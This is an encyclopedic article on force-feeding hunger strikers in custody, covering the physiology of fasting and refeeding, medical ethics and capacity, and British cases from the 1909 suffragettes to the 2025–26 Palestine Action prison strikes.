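# Force-feeding of hunger strikers in custody

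## What a hunger strike is and what force-feeding involves

A hunger strike is a refusal of food for a significant period, as a protest or to press a demand. The hard cases mostly arise in prisons, military camps and immigration detention centres, where the authority holding a person (the custodian) also controls that person's food, medical care and contact with others. Once a detainee has gone without food for several weeks, somebody has to decide whether to let the fast continue, at the risk of death, or to end it by force-feeding. Force-feeding means giving nutrition to a competent person against their will, usually through a tube. British prison staff began force-feeding suffragettes, the campaigners for women's right to vote, in 1909, and custodians in several countries have force-fed hunger strikers since.

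Detainees fast because they seldom have another way to make a demand heard, according to the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), the main international code for doctors on the subject. It adds that strikers hope to bring bad publicity on the authorities and rarely wish to die, though some will accept death. Reyes (1998), drawing on prison visits for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes in *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody* that detainees can be denied petitions, open letters and sometimes any free expression. They can fast without any of these, but they need time, because a striker who collapses in the first week has had no chance to negotiate.

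### Who counts as a hunger striker

*Hunger strike among detainees*, Swiss clinical guidance by Gétaz, Rieder and colleagues (2012), defines a hunger striker as a mentally competent person who, as a protest or to make a demand, takes only water, possibly with salt, minerals or sugar, for more than 72 hours. The doctor first has to rule out other reasons for not eating. A religious fast carries no demand, though Reyes knew of Muslim prisoners whose captors mistook the start of Ramadan for a hunger strike, and who couldn't correct them because they had no common language. Stomach disease or cancer can take away appetite. A patient with anorexia does not recognise the danger of malnutrition, and someone with a psychotic illness may believe the food is poisoned.

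Whether hunger striking is comparable to suicide is contested, because a custodian who can describe a striker as suicidal has a ready reason to intervene. Reyes rejects the comparison, arguing that political strikers want to live better and will risk death for that, much as a soldier does when charging a defended position. This argument holds for the clear cases, but Reyes also describes prisoners with a hopeless sentence or a broken family who stop eating, make little noise about it, and may be more depressed than defiant. A striker can also be both depressed and defiant. *Hunger strikes* (Peel, 1997) cites a study of South African political detainees in which 77 per cent of the strikers were clinically depressed when they reached hospital. Depression does not turn a protest into a suicide attempt, but anyone looking for a psychiatric reason to feed a striker will often be able to cite it.

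Most food refusals end before that point. A prisoner angry about a lost appeal or a change of cell announces a strike, expects the prison doctor to look after him, and gives up within days.

### The course of a fast

Doctors distinguish between a total fast (only water, often with salt), a partial fast (liquids with some sugar or other nourishment) and a dry fast or thirst strike (no food or liquid). The total fast is the usual reference point.

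For the first two or three days the body runs on glycogen, the sugar stored in the liver and muscles. It then makes glucose from amino acids, which it gets by breaking down muscle, including heart muscle. By about day 10 to 14, according to Peel, it runs mainly on fat. The liver turns fat into ketones, which the brain can use in place of glucose, and protein falls to about a tenth of the energy supply. A normally nourished man in principle carries enough fuel for about 80 days, but the body usually fails in other ways before the fuel runs out.

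The Johannes Wier Foundation's *Assistance in Hunger Strikes*, a Dutch manual for doctors, follows the striker through the weeks:

- **First week.** Most people tolerate it well if they drink enough. Hunger pangs fade after a few days, occasionally only after one or two weeks.
- **Rest of the first month.** The pulse slows, blood pressure drops on standing, and dizziness, cold and weakness set in. Reading becomes difficult. After three weeks the doctor should think about hospital.
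- **From about day 40.** The striker begins to feel really ill, with failing hearing and eyesight, double vision, loss of balance, slurred speech, vomiting and internal bleeding.
- **The end.** Euphoria and confusion give way to coma, and death follows within hours.

Hunger strikers lose roughly 10 to 12 kilograms a month. They lose weight fastest at the start, when much of the loss is water and salt. Lean people need medical monitoring once they have lost 10 per cent of their weight, and major problems begin at about 18 per cent. The performer David Blaine, who took only water for 44 days in London, lost 25 per cent, according to *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting*.

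How long a hunger striker can survive is uncertain. The Johannes Wier Foundation compiled 13 deaths, which occurred between day 42 and day 79, on average at day 63. Peel gives 45 to 61 days for the ten prisoners who died in Northern Ireland in 1981, but the upper figure must be too low, because one of them, Bobby Sands, lived for 66 days. The Irish Times' *Health of Palestine Action hunger strikers in UK deteriorating, supporters say* (2026) gives that figure in a report on prisoners in England, one of whom, Heba Muraisi, was then on day 65. James Smith, an emergency physician quoted there, thought better supplements might explain why nobody had yet died. Salt, minerals and vitamins protect against particular complications but supply no calories, so a striker who takes them can look stable while still starving. Sugar prolongs survival further, but people on partial fasts have also died, as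 in the Turkish strikes around 2000.

In a thirst strike, this decline takes only days. The Johannes Wier Foundation puts survival at a week at most, and Gétaz and colleagues put it at "a few days". The Independent's *Palestine Action activist could die ‘within days’ after starting new thirst strike* reports an estimate of three to four days from Rupa Marya, a doctor whose comments a campaign group supplied to the press during a British thirst strike in 2026. Reyes persuaded several prisoners to drop the idea by pointing out that their kidneys would fail before any negotiation could take place. Illness also shortens the time. A diabetic striker cannot safely make the normal switch to ketones and may be in serious danger early.

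### Brain damage and the danger of refeeding

The body needs thiamine (vitamin B1) to use carbohydrate, and a starving person runs short of it. The resulting brain damage, called Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, has an acute and a lasting form. The acute form, Wernicke's encephalopathy, causes abnormal eye movements, loss of balance and confusion, and can end in coma. In the lasting form, Korsakoff's syndrome, patients lose old memories, cannot form new ones, and fill the gaps with invented ones.

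Thiamine deficiency can cause damage before a striker seems close to death. One man in the Johannes Wier Foundation's manual had jerking eyes, a tremor and clouded consciousness on day 38. He had consented to treatment beforehand, and his doctors gave him intravenous food and B vitamins for three days. He could feed himself after six days, but his balance took a month to return and his dizziness lasted three months. Peel mentions strikers whose friends tried to help by bringing them small amounts of chocolate, but sugar without thiamine makes the deficiency worse because it uses up what little remains.

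Feeding a starved person is itself hazardous. During starvation the cells lose phosphate, potassium and magnesium, though blood levels may still look normal. When the person receives carbohydrate again, insulin rises sharply and the cells take these minerals back in, so blood levels fall sharply. The kidneys also retain salt and water, and the extra fluid strains a heart that has lost muscle. This condition, called refeeding syndrome, can cause seizures, an irregular heartbeat, heart failure and sudden death, usually within four days of the first feed. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* describes how Allied doctors encountered it on a large scale in 1945, when survivors of the Nazi camps sickened and died after their rescuers fed them quickly.

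To prevent refeeding syndrome, doctors give thiamine before any glucose, start with few calories, and test the blood before feeding and then daily for four days. Thiamine alone is not enough because it does not affect the mineral shifts, according to *Thiamine Use in Hospitalized Patients*. Gétaz and colleagues found no figures for how often hunger strikers develop the syndrome, so its frequency in prisons is unknown. But refeeding is sometimes handled badly. Three German prisoners who ended a 44-day fast in a Dutch prison in 1978 each gained three kilograms in three days, nearly all of it water. When the last British strikers stopped in 2026, families and medical staff complained that hospitals had discharged people too soon, according to Middle East Eye's *Palestine Action*.

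This is relevant to the claim that force-feeding saves lives. The first feeds after a long fast are risky even for a willing patient, and someone who is resisting the tube may well refuse the blood tests too.

### Feeding by tube

Nasogastric feeding is a routine hospital procedure when the patient cooperates. A nurse measures the tube against the patient's body, lubricates the tip and slides it through one nostril while the patient sits up and swallows sips of water. Swallowing helps steer the tube into the gullet and away from the windpipe. Before feeding starts, staff check the position of the tip by X-ray or by testing the acidity of fluid drawn up the tube. Gagging, nosebleeds and a sore throat are common. A more serious error is placing the tube in the airway, which sends feed into the lungs.

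A patient who resists loses most of these safeguards. He or she will not swallow on request or keep still, and may retch or vomit while staff hold his or her head. In an account reprinted in *Forced to Live*, Marion Price, an Irish republican prisoner in 1973, described four male officers tying her into a chair with sheets, a metal device forcing her jaw apart and a rubber tube going down through a wooden clamp. Staff fed her through the mouth, which is the other common route.

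Force-feeding has killed people. The Johannes Wier Foundation lists the causes of death as pneumonia from inhaled feed, inflammation of the stomach, suffocation and disturbed heart rhythm, and notes that British doctors warned of the same dangers in 1912 and 1974. Two prisoners in the Middle East died in the early 1980s after staff ran liquid food into the windpipe, according to Reyes (2007), in *Force-Feeding and Coercion*. These deaths don't show how often force-feeding kills. The Indian activist Irom Sharmila survived a 16-year protest because the authorities kept feeding her through the nose, according to Business Standard's *What happens to the body during a prolonged hunger strike?* Force-feeding can therefore keep someone alive for years, but it does not necessarily keep them well. An American prisoner whom staff force-fed during four strikes in 250 days still lost 14 kilograms.

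Hospitals also tube-feed some patients with severe eating disorders under restraint. Fuller, Tan and Nicholls (2024) interviewed 36 patients, carers and clinicians for *Nasogastric tube feeding under restraint*, who described immediate and lasting harm to the patient as well as benefits. Nurses in *Holding the line* thought it was sometimes necessary but called it the most invasive form of coercion they used. The justification on those wards is that the illness distorts the patient's judgement about food. A competent hunger striker has no such illness, so the justification does not apply.

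Artificial feeding is any feeding by tube or drip. A striker may agree to it, sometimes gladly, because it gives them more time. It becomes force-feeding when a competent person refuses it, whether or not anyone has to hold that person down. Officials tend to prefer the milder term. Reyes describes authorities who called their practice "artificial feeding" and claimed that the prisoners had tacitly agreed.

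### Capacity, advance refusal and dual loyalty

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision about one's own treatment. According to *Redesigning Prison Healthcare*, an article on prison medicine, patients have capacity if they can understand, retain, weigh and communicate the relevant information, and a psychiatric diagnosis does not settle the question. The test is awkward to apply in prison. One clinician interviewed for *A hidden challenge exploring food refusal in prisons* described having to assess a man without knowing what he was normally like. Doctors also disagree about when starvation itself takes capacity away. The Johannes Wier Foundation holds that the mind stays clear until the last phase, apart from apathy and poor concentration, whereas *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a strike by asylum seekers in Germany, lists amnesia, delusions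 and psychotic episodes among the possible effects. Both can be true of different strikers, so capacity has to be reassessed as a strike continues.

An advance refusal is an instruction, given while competent, not to be treated or fed after losing capacity. Without one, a striker's refusal may lapse once he or she loses capacity. Gétaz and colleagues want the striker to sign while still competent, but they caution that a signed paper can lock a person into a position he or she might otherwise have abandoned. In custody, it may also be unclear whether the striker signed freely, since fellow prisoners or a political leadership may have pressed for the signature. The British *Guidelines for the clinical management of people refusing food* (2018) therefore set out a separate procedure for recording such decisions in custody.

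Dual loyalty is a doctor's conflict between duty to the patient and duty to the employer. Most prison doctors work for the prison or justice authority that the striker is protesting against. This conflict can also harm the striker, who may distrust the doctor and mistake an honest warning about thiamine for a trick to end the fast. Dutch practice since the 1970s has been to bring in a "doctor of confidence" from outside the prison service. Gétaz and colleagues propose moving responsibility for prison medicine entirely to the health ministry.

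### Timing, and who decides

A striker who starts out healthy normally stays mentally competent for weeks and loses capacity near the end, perhaps only hours before death. A custodian who intends to prevent the death can therefore overrule the striker's refusal while the striker is awake and objecting, or wait until the striker can no longer object and overrule the earlier refusal.

Early feeding carries a lower risk of refeeding syndrome but is the hardest to justify medically. A prison doctor in the Middle East told Reyes that with more than 2,000 prisoners on strike, he had to order force-feeding to save their lives. They had fasted for 10 to 12 days, which is too short to put a healthy adult in danger that requires tube feeding. Waiting avoids the struggle and allows time for a settlement or a change of mind. However, doctors then have very little time to treat a starved body, and there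 is a real chance that the patient will survive with permanent brain damage.

Hunger strikers have disagreed about late rescue. A prisoner in the Caucasus, whom staff put on a drip once he was too weak to resist, first protested to Reyes and then quietly admitted that he was happy to be alive. Some of the Northern Irish strikers of 1981 told their families that they would never forgive them for asking doctors to step in. A custodian who waits to intervene cannot know whether the striker will welcome the rescue or resent it.

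Whether a hunger striker is fed may be up to the striker, a doctor, the custodian or a judge. The ICRC holds that accepting or refusing treatment is the detainee's choice. A doctor may decide on clinical or personal grounds; one in Latin America announced early in a strike that his religion would not let him allow a prisoner to starve. The custodian may follow a standing rule, as in the Caucasus, where the prison regulations dated from the Soviet Union. A judge may decide at the custodian's request, sometimes after hearing only one side (an ex parte order). Relatives occasionally decide for the striker. In Northern Ireland, doctors followed a prisoner's refusal for as long as he could express it, and after that his family could ask them to save him.

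## British prisons: force-feeding from 1909, its end in 1974 and practice since

British governments first ordered prison doctors to force-feed hunger strikers in 1909 and stopped expecting it of them in 1974. Home Secretaries, the ministers then responsible for prisons, made both changes without legislation, by telling doctors what the government wanted. Judges ruled in 1909 that force-feeding was lawful, and in 1994 that it was lawful not to force-feed a prisoner who was mentally competent to refuse food.

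### The first strikes and the order to feed

Marion Wallace Dunlop, an artist and suffragette, stopped eating in Holloway prison in London in July 1909. A magistrate had jailed her for stencilling a passage from the Bill of Rights on a wall in Parliament, and she wanted the prison to treat her as a political prisoner. The authorities released her after 91 hours without food. Other suffragettes copied her that summer and also got out within days, so a woman with a month to serve could end her sentence by fasting for less than a week.

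Ministers changed policy in September 1909, after suffragettes disrupted a visit to Birmingham by the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith. According to Hansard (1909), the official record of Parliament, the Home Office minister Charles Masterman told MPs that the Prison Commissioners had instructed the doctor at Winson Green prison to prevent the women from "committing suicide by starvation". The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, had approved the order. Keir Hardie, a Labour MP, asked which regulation allowed it. Masterman said there was none, beyond the general duty of those in charge of prisoners to prevent "the felony of suicide". He described force-feeding as ordinary hospital practice and said that only one of nine women had received it in full.

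Hardie replied that the last man treated this way had died. The next day another MP, Hilaire Belloc, asked about what was probably the same case, a petty offender who had refused food after a flogging that year and died after being force-fed (Hansard, 1909). Ministers therefore heard within days of the first feeds that the procedure might kill.

Gladstone told Hardie in November 1909 that when doctors reported a prisoner medically unfit for artificial feeding, he advised the remission of her sentence so that she could be released (Hansard, 1909). In principle, then, only prisoners considered fit enough were force-fed.

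Lady Constance Lytton, the daughter of a viceroy of India, suspected that a prisoner's rank also affected her treatment. Newcastle prison had released her in October 1909 after a short fast, citing her weak heart. In January 1910 she cut her hair, put on cheap clothes and got herself arrested in Liverpool as Jane Warton, a seamstress. The doctor at Walton prison force-fed her eight times without properly examining her heart, and the authorities released her once they learned who she was. The comparison is unusually clean because the same woman, with the same heart condition, was treated differently under each name, though one case cannot show how doctors treated working-class prisoners in general. Lytton had a stroke in 1912 that left her partly paralysed. Her supporters blamed the feeding, though her heart disease could also explain it.

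### *Leigh v Gladstone*

Mary Leigh, one of the nine women at Winson Green, sued the prison governor, the prison doctor, Ernest Helby, and Gladstone for assault. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Alverstone, heard the case with a jury in December 1909.

According to Papers Past's *Forcible Feeding*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the trial, Leigh testified that staff tied her into an armchair with a towel while Helby pulled her mouth open with his fingers and nurses spooned in milk and brandy. Later they fed her through her right nostril with a tube about two yards long. She twice barricaded her cell, and people in court laughed when Alverstone said she had "held the fort" the first time. Helby said that she was days rather than weeks from starving to death when he began, that he had been as gentle as possible, and that the feeding had done her no harm.

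Forcing a tube into someone is battery unless the law excuses it. Alverstone reasoned that prison officials had a duty to preserve prisoners' health and, all the more so, their lives. An Irish MP later read this formula into Hansard (1920). If feeding was necessary to carry out that duty, and the staff did it properly, they had committed no wrong. The jury therefore had to decide only whether Leigh had been in danger and whether Helby had used proper means. The jurors conferred for about two minutes without leaving the box and found for the defendants. Lawyers classify the ruling as one of necessity, which Solicitors Journal's *The power of autonomy* describes as a complete defence to battery. The article adds that the necessity argument even covered attempts to feed suffragettes through the rectum.

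The finding that Leigh was close to death is hard to accept. By her own account she had refused food for about three days when Helby started force-feeding her, and a healthy adult who drinks water survives for weeks. Doctors knew this at the time. James Barr, a physician who wrote to the Prison Commissioners about another striker in 1910, thought any ordinary person could last a couple of weeks on water alone.

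The government had also partly created the necessity. Prison doctors had previously been able to order a woman's release when her fast endangered her life, but Helby had instructions not to release Leigh on health grounds, according to Boyce (2022) in *Forcible feeding the kind way*. Release would have preserved her life too, but the Home Secretary, who was one of the defendants, had ruled it out, leaving feeding as the only way to keep her alive.

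A judge today would start with a sane adult's refusal, but Alverstone did not treat it as a reason to stop force-feeding. Suicide was still a crime, and he described a duty that officials owed to the Crown's prisoners regardless of what the prisoners wanted.

Boyce portrays Helby sympathetically. Helby tried persuasion, then a feeding cup, then a spoon, and at one point offered Leigh a compromise in which he would put a hand on her shoulder, tell her she must eat, and let that count as force. She declined. Other doctors were rougher, and some suffragettes reported slaps and insults. But even Sylvia Pankhurst, describing how a force-fed prisoner and two friends attacked a Holloway doctor with a whip, blamed the government, because a doctor who disobeyed the Home Secretary would have lost his job, a clear case of dual loyalty.

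Ministers relied on the judgment for years. Reginald McKenna, who became Home Secretary in 1911, refused an inquiry into force-feeding, saying that *Leigh v Gladstone* had settled the law (Hansard, 1912). He added that asylum staff fed patients by tube every day, in hundreds of cases, and that the tube itself posed no danger. He applied the duty to unconvicted prisoners too, in an answer reported in Hansard's *forcible feeding prisoners on remand*.

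### Release and rearrest under the 1913 Act

The Lord Chancellor, Viscount Haldane, gave the figures for 1912 in Hansard (1913). Of 240 imprisoned women, doctors force-fed 57, and the authorities released another 26 because illness made further feeding too risky. Haldane thought this showed that critics were exaggerating, but about a third of the women were either force-fed or released early.

McKenna wanted an alternative to both. When he presented his bill to the Commons in April 1913, he told MPs that he could release a striker, force-feed her, or leave food in her cell and let her die if she did not eat it (Hansard, 1913). He said supporters of the last option always told him that the women would eat once they knew they would otherwise die. He rejected it because he saw no courage in "taking a risk at the expense of another person's life", particularly when many of the women had only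 broken windows. His objection still applies to anyone who proposes to call a striker's bluff. He could release a prisoner serving an ordinary sentence only by cancelling the rest of it, so a striker who was too ill to be force-fed went free permanently.

The Prisoners (Temporary Discharge for Ill-Health) Act allowed the Home Secretary to send a prisoner home temporarily if her poor health was "due in whole or in part to the prisoner's own conduct in prison", in the wording of the bill given in Hansard (1913). The time she spent at home did not count towards her sentence. She was released on a licence with a return date, and had to report any change of address and keep the law. If she failed to return, the police could arrest her without a warrant. The House of Lords passed the bill in a single sitting on 24 April, after Haldane warned that half a dozen strikers would otherwise soon be released.

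People called it the Cat and Mouse Act because the state repeatedly released and rearrested the same prisoners. M'Curdy, the MP who opened the attack on the bill, said that it created a new offence of being unwell through one's own fault, for which the Home Secretary could impose fresh imprisonment as often as he liked, without a judge or jury. McKenna promised to abandon force-feeding "in ordinary cases", but he wanted to keep the power for prisoners who posed a real danger and were determined to offend again. M'Curdy pointed out that this exception could cover the suffragettes, since they fitted that description.

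In October 1913 the Home Office announced that it would not release Mary Richardson and Rachel Peace, who were charged with arson, according to a newspaper of the time cited in Word Histories' *hunger strikes and ‘the Cat-and-Mouse Act’* (2016). Force-feeding continued alongside the Cat and Mouse Act until the suffragettes suspended their campaign when war broke out in August 1914.

When the government did release women under the Act, it kept them alive without force-feeding, but the Act did little to make them serve their sentences. Emmeline Pankhurst, the movement's leader, was sentenced to three years' penal servitude in April 1913. After repeated fasts, releases and arrests, she had served only a few weeks of it when war began. Others went into hiding. Each new arrest started another fast when the woman had barely recovered from the last, so the Act replaced one serious injury to health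 with a series of smaller ones. It also undercut the reasoning in *Leigh v Gladstone*, because it showed that the state could meet its duty to preserve life by releasing the prisoner.

### Ashe and MacSwiney

Irish republicans took up the hunger strike after the Easter Rising of 1916. Thomas Ashe, a commander in the rising, stopped eating in Mountjoy prison in Dublin in September 1917 to demand political status. Staff took away his bed and boots, and he lay on his cell floor before the feeding started. He collapsed after a doctor fed him by tube on 25 September and died in hospital within hours. The inquest jury blamed his treatment in the cell and the forced feeding. Ashe had fasted for less than a week, so starvation alone is very unlikely to have killed him.

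The authorities in Ireland largely gave up force-feeding after this. Hansard for March 1920 records the MP Edward Kelly pointing out that ministers were now declaring that they were ready to let hunger strikers starve, and asking how this fitted with the duty Alverstone had laid down. The minister, Major Baird, replied that the point didn't arise, because the prisoner in question had gone to a nursing home and was eating.

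Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, began a hunger strike when he was arrested in August 1920 and continued it in Brixton prison in London after a court martial sentenced him to two years. The cabinet refused to release him. Doctors did not force-feed him while he was conscious, but they gave him nourishment in his last days, when he was delirious or in a coma. He died on 25 October, the 74th day of his hunger strike, and newspapers around the world covered his death.

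The legal duty to preserve prisoners' lives was the same in 1920 as in 1909. Officials had cited it to force-feed suffragettes a few days into a fast, but did not cite it to feed MacSwiney, who took ten weeks to die. Politics explains the difference better than law. A released suffragette might break more windows, but releasing MacSwiney would have conceded that a rebel could defeat a British court, and force-feeding him risked another death like Ashe's.

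### The Price sisters and the statement of 1974

Prison doctors in England continued force-feeding, including of some prisoners who had no political cause. In January 1974, Robert Carr, the Home Secretary, told MPs about a Jewish prisoner convicted of robbery who had refused meals since October 1971, when staff served his kosher margarine with a contaminated spatula. Doctors had been feeding him artificially for over two years. Carr was replying to a question in Hansard (1974) from Roy Jenkins, who was then in opposition and became Home Secretary a few weeks later.

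Jenkins inherited the much harder case of Dolours and Marian Price, who had received life sentences in November 1973 for their part in the Irish Republican Army (IRA) car bombings in London that March. They stopped eating and demanded a transfer to a prison in Northern Ireland. Doctors at Brixton force-fed them for 167 days, from 3 December to 18 May 1974.

The doctors stopped force-feeding the Price sisters because the sisters had begun to resist in earnest. Jenkins said in Hansard's *Price sisters* that so-called forcible feeding depends on "a certain minimal degree of co-operation", and the doctors thought it too dangerous without that. He insisted that stopping was a medical judgment, as the decision to feed had been, and not a policy of letting prisoners die. Neither he nor the Home Office, he said, could direct that judgment. This is difficult to reconcile with 1909, when the Prison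 Commissioners had directed the doctors' decisions. One MP asked whether it was wise to leave such a political decision to doctors, and Jenkins said he would hesitate greatly before letting a layman give the orders.

His explanation weakened the case for force-feeding. That day he repeated the traditional view that a prison doctor neglected his duty if he let a hunger striker's health decline without trying to help. But a prisoner who struggled could make feeding more dangerous than the fast, and the doctor's duty was then not to feed. The policy therefore worked best on prisoners who partly accepted it.

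Michael Gaughan, another IRA prisoner, died a fortnight later, on 3 June, aged 24, after about nine weeks on hunger strike. He and Frank Stagg had joined the strike at the end of March on the Isle of Wight. According to a fiercely anti-Jenkins republican text on the Social History Portal, a third man, Paul Holmes, fasted with them briefly, until they persuaded him to stop. A written answer in Hansard (1974) says that, as of 22 May, doctors had been force-feeding two men since December and had intermittently given artificial feeding to two others, on strike since 30 March. The official cause of Gaughan's death was pneumonia, but his family believed that a feeding tube had injured his lung. Feed in the airway causes pneumonia, but starvation also makes people prone to it, so the diagnosis doesn't settle what killed him.

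The Price sisters ended their strike days later, after being assured of an eventual transfer. The government moved them to Armagh in March 1975. Both later suffered from severe, nearly fatal eating disorders, and the authorities released them on health grounds in the early 1980s or just before. Force-feeding had kept them alive through a potentially fatal strike, but it may have contributed to these disorders.

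On 17 July 1974 Jenkins announced a new procedure, which Hansard (1974) gives in full. When a prisoner persistently refused food, the prison doctor would first check that illness had not impaired his "capacity for rational judgment". If satisfied, the doctor would ask an outside consultant to confirm this opinion. Staff would then tell the prisoner that food and medical supervision remained available, that he might have to move to the prison hospital, and that no rule obliged the doctor to feed him artificially. Finally, they would warn him plainly that his health might be allowed to deteriorate unless he asked for help. The Secretaries of State for Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same procedure, and the Northern Ireland Office (1974) issued the text from Stormont Castle that day.

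Jenkins removed the expectation that prison doctors would force-feed hunger strikers but left them the power to do so. He did not amend the prison rules, and he said he could not instruct doctors how to interpret their clinical duty, so a doctor who still force-fed a competent striker broke no rule. He restated the common-law duty more loosely than Alverstone had, as a duty to take reasonable steps to preserve health and life, and said that those steps had to take account of the dangers of feeding a person who resisted. In summary, he said that a prison doctor should treat a striker as nearly as possible like a free man or woman.

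Questions from two MPs exposed gaps in the safeguard. Alan Beith asked whether a doctor who found a prisoner mentally *impaired* needed a second opinion before feeding him. Jenkins said no, so the safeguard applied only to a decision to leave a prisoner alone. Colin Phipps asked whether doctors would keep reassessing a striker in case he became unable to decide, as every striker does if the fast goes on long enough. Jenkins conceded that this might come up and hoped that Phipps would "not press that point too much".

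The change had support from medical bodies and MPs. The British Medical Association (BMA) had just issued a statement defending doctors' clinical freedom in such cases, and a year later the World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Tokyo against force-feeding competent prisoners. Renée Short, a Labour MP, welcomed the end of a "barbaric practice". Beith thought the change would deprive terrorists of propaganda. Norman Fowler, a Conservative, wanted a promise that there would be no deals with strikers, but Jenkins declined to add one.

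Stagg tested the policy when he went on hunger strike again in Wakefield prison. He was not force-fed, and died in February 1976 after 62 days. Weeks later a minister confirmed that the 1974 statement still stood, and said she had no figures for how many prisoners had been force-fed in the previous ten years (Hansard, 1976). Without those figures, nobody can calculate how often force-feeding saved or ended a life in the decade when British doctors last relied on it.

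### The ten deaths of 1981

Republican prisoners in the Maze prison near Belfast began a hunger strike on 1 March 1981. They wanted the status of political prisoners, and specifically demanded their own clothes, no prison work, free association, more visits and parcels, and the return of lost remission. Bobby Sands started first and the others joined at intervals to make the crisis last for months. Sands won a seat in Parliament in April and died on 5 May. Nine more men died by 20 August, after fasts of 46 to 73 days.

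Margaret Thatcher's government neither force-fed the men nor granted their demands while the strike lasted. It could cite the 1974 procedure, which already applied in Northern Ireland, and ministers said that the prisoners had chosen to die. The prisoners' supporters replied that the government had chosen to let them die, since it could have ended the strike by settling it. Both claims can be true, because a policy of respecting a prisoner's refusal of food does not determine whether the custodian should negotiate.

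Jenkins had avoided the question of what happens once a striker can no longer decide, and it fell to the families to answer it. In late July Paddy Quinn's mother asked doctors to treat her son after he had lost the ability to refuse, and they saved him. Relatives of Pat McGeown, Matt Devlin and Laurence McKeown did the same over the next six weeks. McKeown had gone 70 days without food. A Catholic priest, Denis Faul, encouraged the families to intervene, against the wishes of the republican leadership. By the end of September most relatives of the remaining strikers had said they would step in, so further fasts could no longer end in death, and the prisoners called off the strike on 3 October. Three days later the government announced that prisoners could wear their own clothes.

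Relatives had no clear legal right to consent on behalf of an adult, so letting them decide was a working practice of doctors and prison officials more than a rule. The relatives loved the striker and were also under heavy pressure, from the movement to hold firm and from the church to give in. The survivors lived because relatives made this decision, which overrode some refusals that the men had made carefully and repeatedly while competent.

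### *Robb* and the exception for mental disorder

No English court examined the policy until 1994, when the Home Secretary asked for a ruling on Derek Robb, a prisoner on hunger strike whose doctors agreed that he had capacity. Mr Justice Thorpe gave judgment on 4 October 1994, though the law report is dated 1995. He declared that prison and medical staff could lawfully abide by Robb's refusal, according to a summary in The Independent. He applied the principle that doctors must respect the wishes of an adult of sound mind who refuses life-prolonging care, "however unreasonably".

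Thorpe gave no weight to *Leigh v Gladstone*. Parliament had abolished the crime of suicide in 1961, and judges had since held that a competent patient may refuse any treatment. He found that Robb kept this right in prison, and that the state's interests in preserving life, preventing suicide and protecting the integrity of medicine did not outweigh his choice. In weighing those interests, Thorpe drew on a Californian decision, though most American courts have reached the opposite conclusion.

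The ruling is weakened because both sides wanted the declaration, so nobody argued against it, and because it said only what staff *may* do. Official statements since then have left some room for exceptions. In a 1995 answer in Hansard, the prisons minister distinguished prisoners who refuse food while of sound mind from those whose mental illness prevents a rational judgment. A later minister, Paul Boateng, said in Hansard's *fasting prisons* that prisoners of sound mind "cannot usually" be fed against their will.

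Ian Brady was serving life for murdering children in the 1960s and had been in Ashworth, a secure psychiatric hospital, for most of the time since 1985. *Treatment for Mental Disorder*, a case note by Foster, a solicitor at the charity Mind, describes how six staff in riot gear entered his room in September 1999, strip-searched him and moved him to another ward without saying why. His arm was injured, possibly broken. Brady stopped eating in protest, and from 29 October the hospital fed him through a nasogastric tube, which he neither consented to nor resisted.

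The hospital relied on section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows staff to treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent. Brady challenged this in court. The psychiatrists agreed that he had a personality disorder. His own expert, Professor Maden, thought that a person without the disorder might rationally have done the same, but his treating doctor, Dr Collins, thought that the disorder had caused the refusal. In March 2000 Mr Justice Maurice Kay sided with Collins, calling Brady's response to the move wholly disproportionate. The judge held that it did not matter whether a healthy person might have made the same choice, because Brady's choice had resulted from his disorder. He also found that Brady had lacked the capacity to make decisions about food since late October, even though he was highly intelligent and understood the risks.

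Foster questioned whether feeding him was treatment for the disorder. Even if the disorder caused the hunger strike, feeding kept him alive but did nothing for his personality. Foster found the reasoning on capacity easier to defend and wished that the judge had relied on it alone. But if doctors may infer incapacity from how stubbornly a man fights his custodian, they can treat a determined protest as evidence that the protester lacks capacity.

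The hospital's barrister, Nigel Pleming, also argued that *Robb* had only established that staff had no *duty* to feed a competent striker, which left open whether they had a *power* to. Judges had already held that police and prison officers must take reasonable care to stop prisoners killing themselves. Maurice Kay thought it would be "somewhat odd" if officials had to take care to prevent a hanging but could do nothing about starvation, though he did not decide the point.

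Later law has narrowed the gap without closing it. In another hunger-strike case in 2013, the judge, Baker, allowed an NHS trust to feed "Dr A", a hospital patient whose refusal stemmed from a delusional disorder. He authorised feeding because the man lacked capacity, but did not accept that it counted as treatment for the disorder under the Mental Health Act, a position close to Foster's. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 had already given advance refusals a firm basis in England and Wales. Doctors must follow one that is written, signed and witnessed and says that it applies even if life is at risk. A striker in an English prison can therefore refuse feeding in advance, so that the decision does not fall to his family as it did in 1981, unless doctors move him to a psychiatric hospital and can show that feeding treats a mental disorder.

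### Prisoners for Palestine, 2025–26

The largest recent hunger strike in British prisons began on 2 November 2025 under the name Prisoners for Palestine. Eight prisoners joined it while awaiting trial over alleged break-ins by Palestine Action, a protest group that the government had banned as a terrorist organisation. The charges concerned a factory near Bristol owned by the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, and the Brize Norton air base. The strikers wanted bail, fair trials, an end to interference with their post, the lifting of the ban and the closure of Elbit's British sites.

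None of the eight hunger strikers died or was force-fed. Heba Muraisi fasted for 73 days, one day fewer than MacSwiney, and Kamran Ahmed for 66. Teuta Hoxha stopped in early January after about 58 days. Qesser Zuhrah and Amu Gib fasted for about seven weeks and Jon Cink for about six. Lewie Chiaramello, who has diabetes, fasted on alternate days. Muraisi, Ahmed and Chiaramello ended their strike on 14 January 2026, and the group claimed a victory because Elbit had failed to win a large army training contract. Umer Khalid had stopped early, but he resumed in January and briefly refused water as well before ending his strike.

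Several strikers spent time in hospital, and most of the disputes concerned their journey there and their treatment inside. Relatives and supporters said that staff had delayed an ambulance for Zuhrah, that officers kept patients in handcuffs or chained to guards, and that families could not find out how their relatives were. Ministers maintained that the prisons had followed procedure but would not discuss individuals. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, cited data protection law, which is a proper reason, but it means the public has only general assurances in response to detailed allegations.

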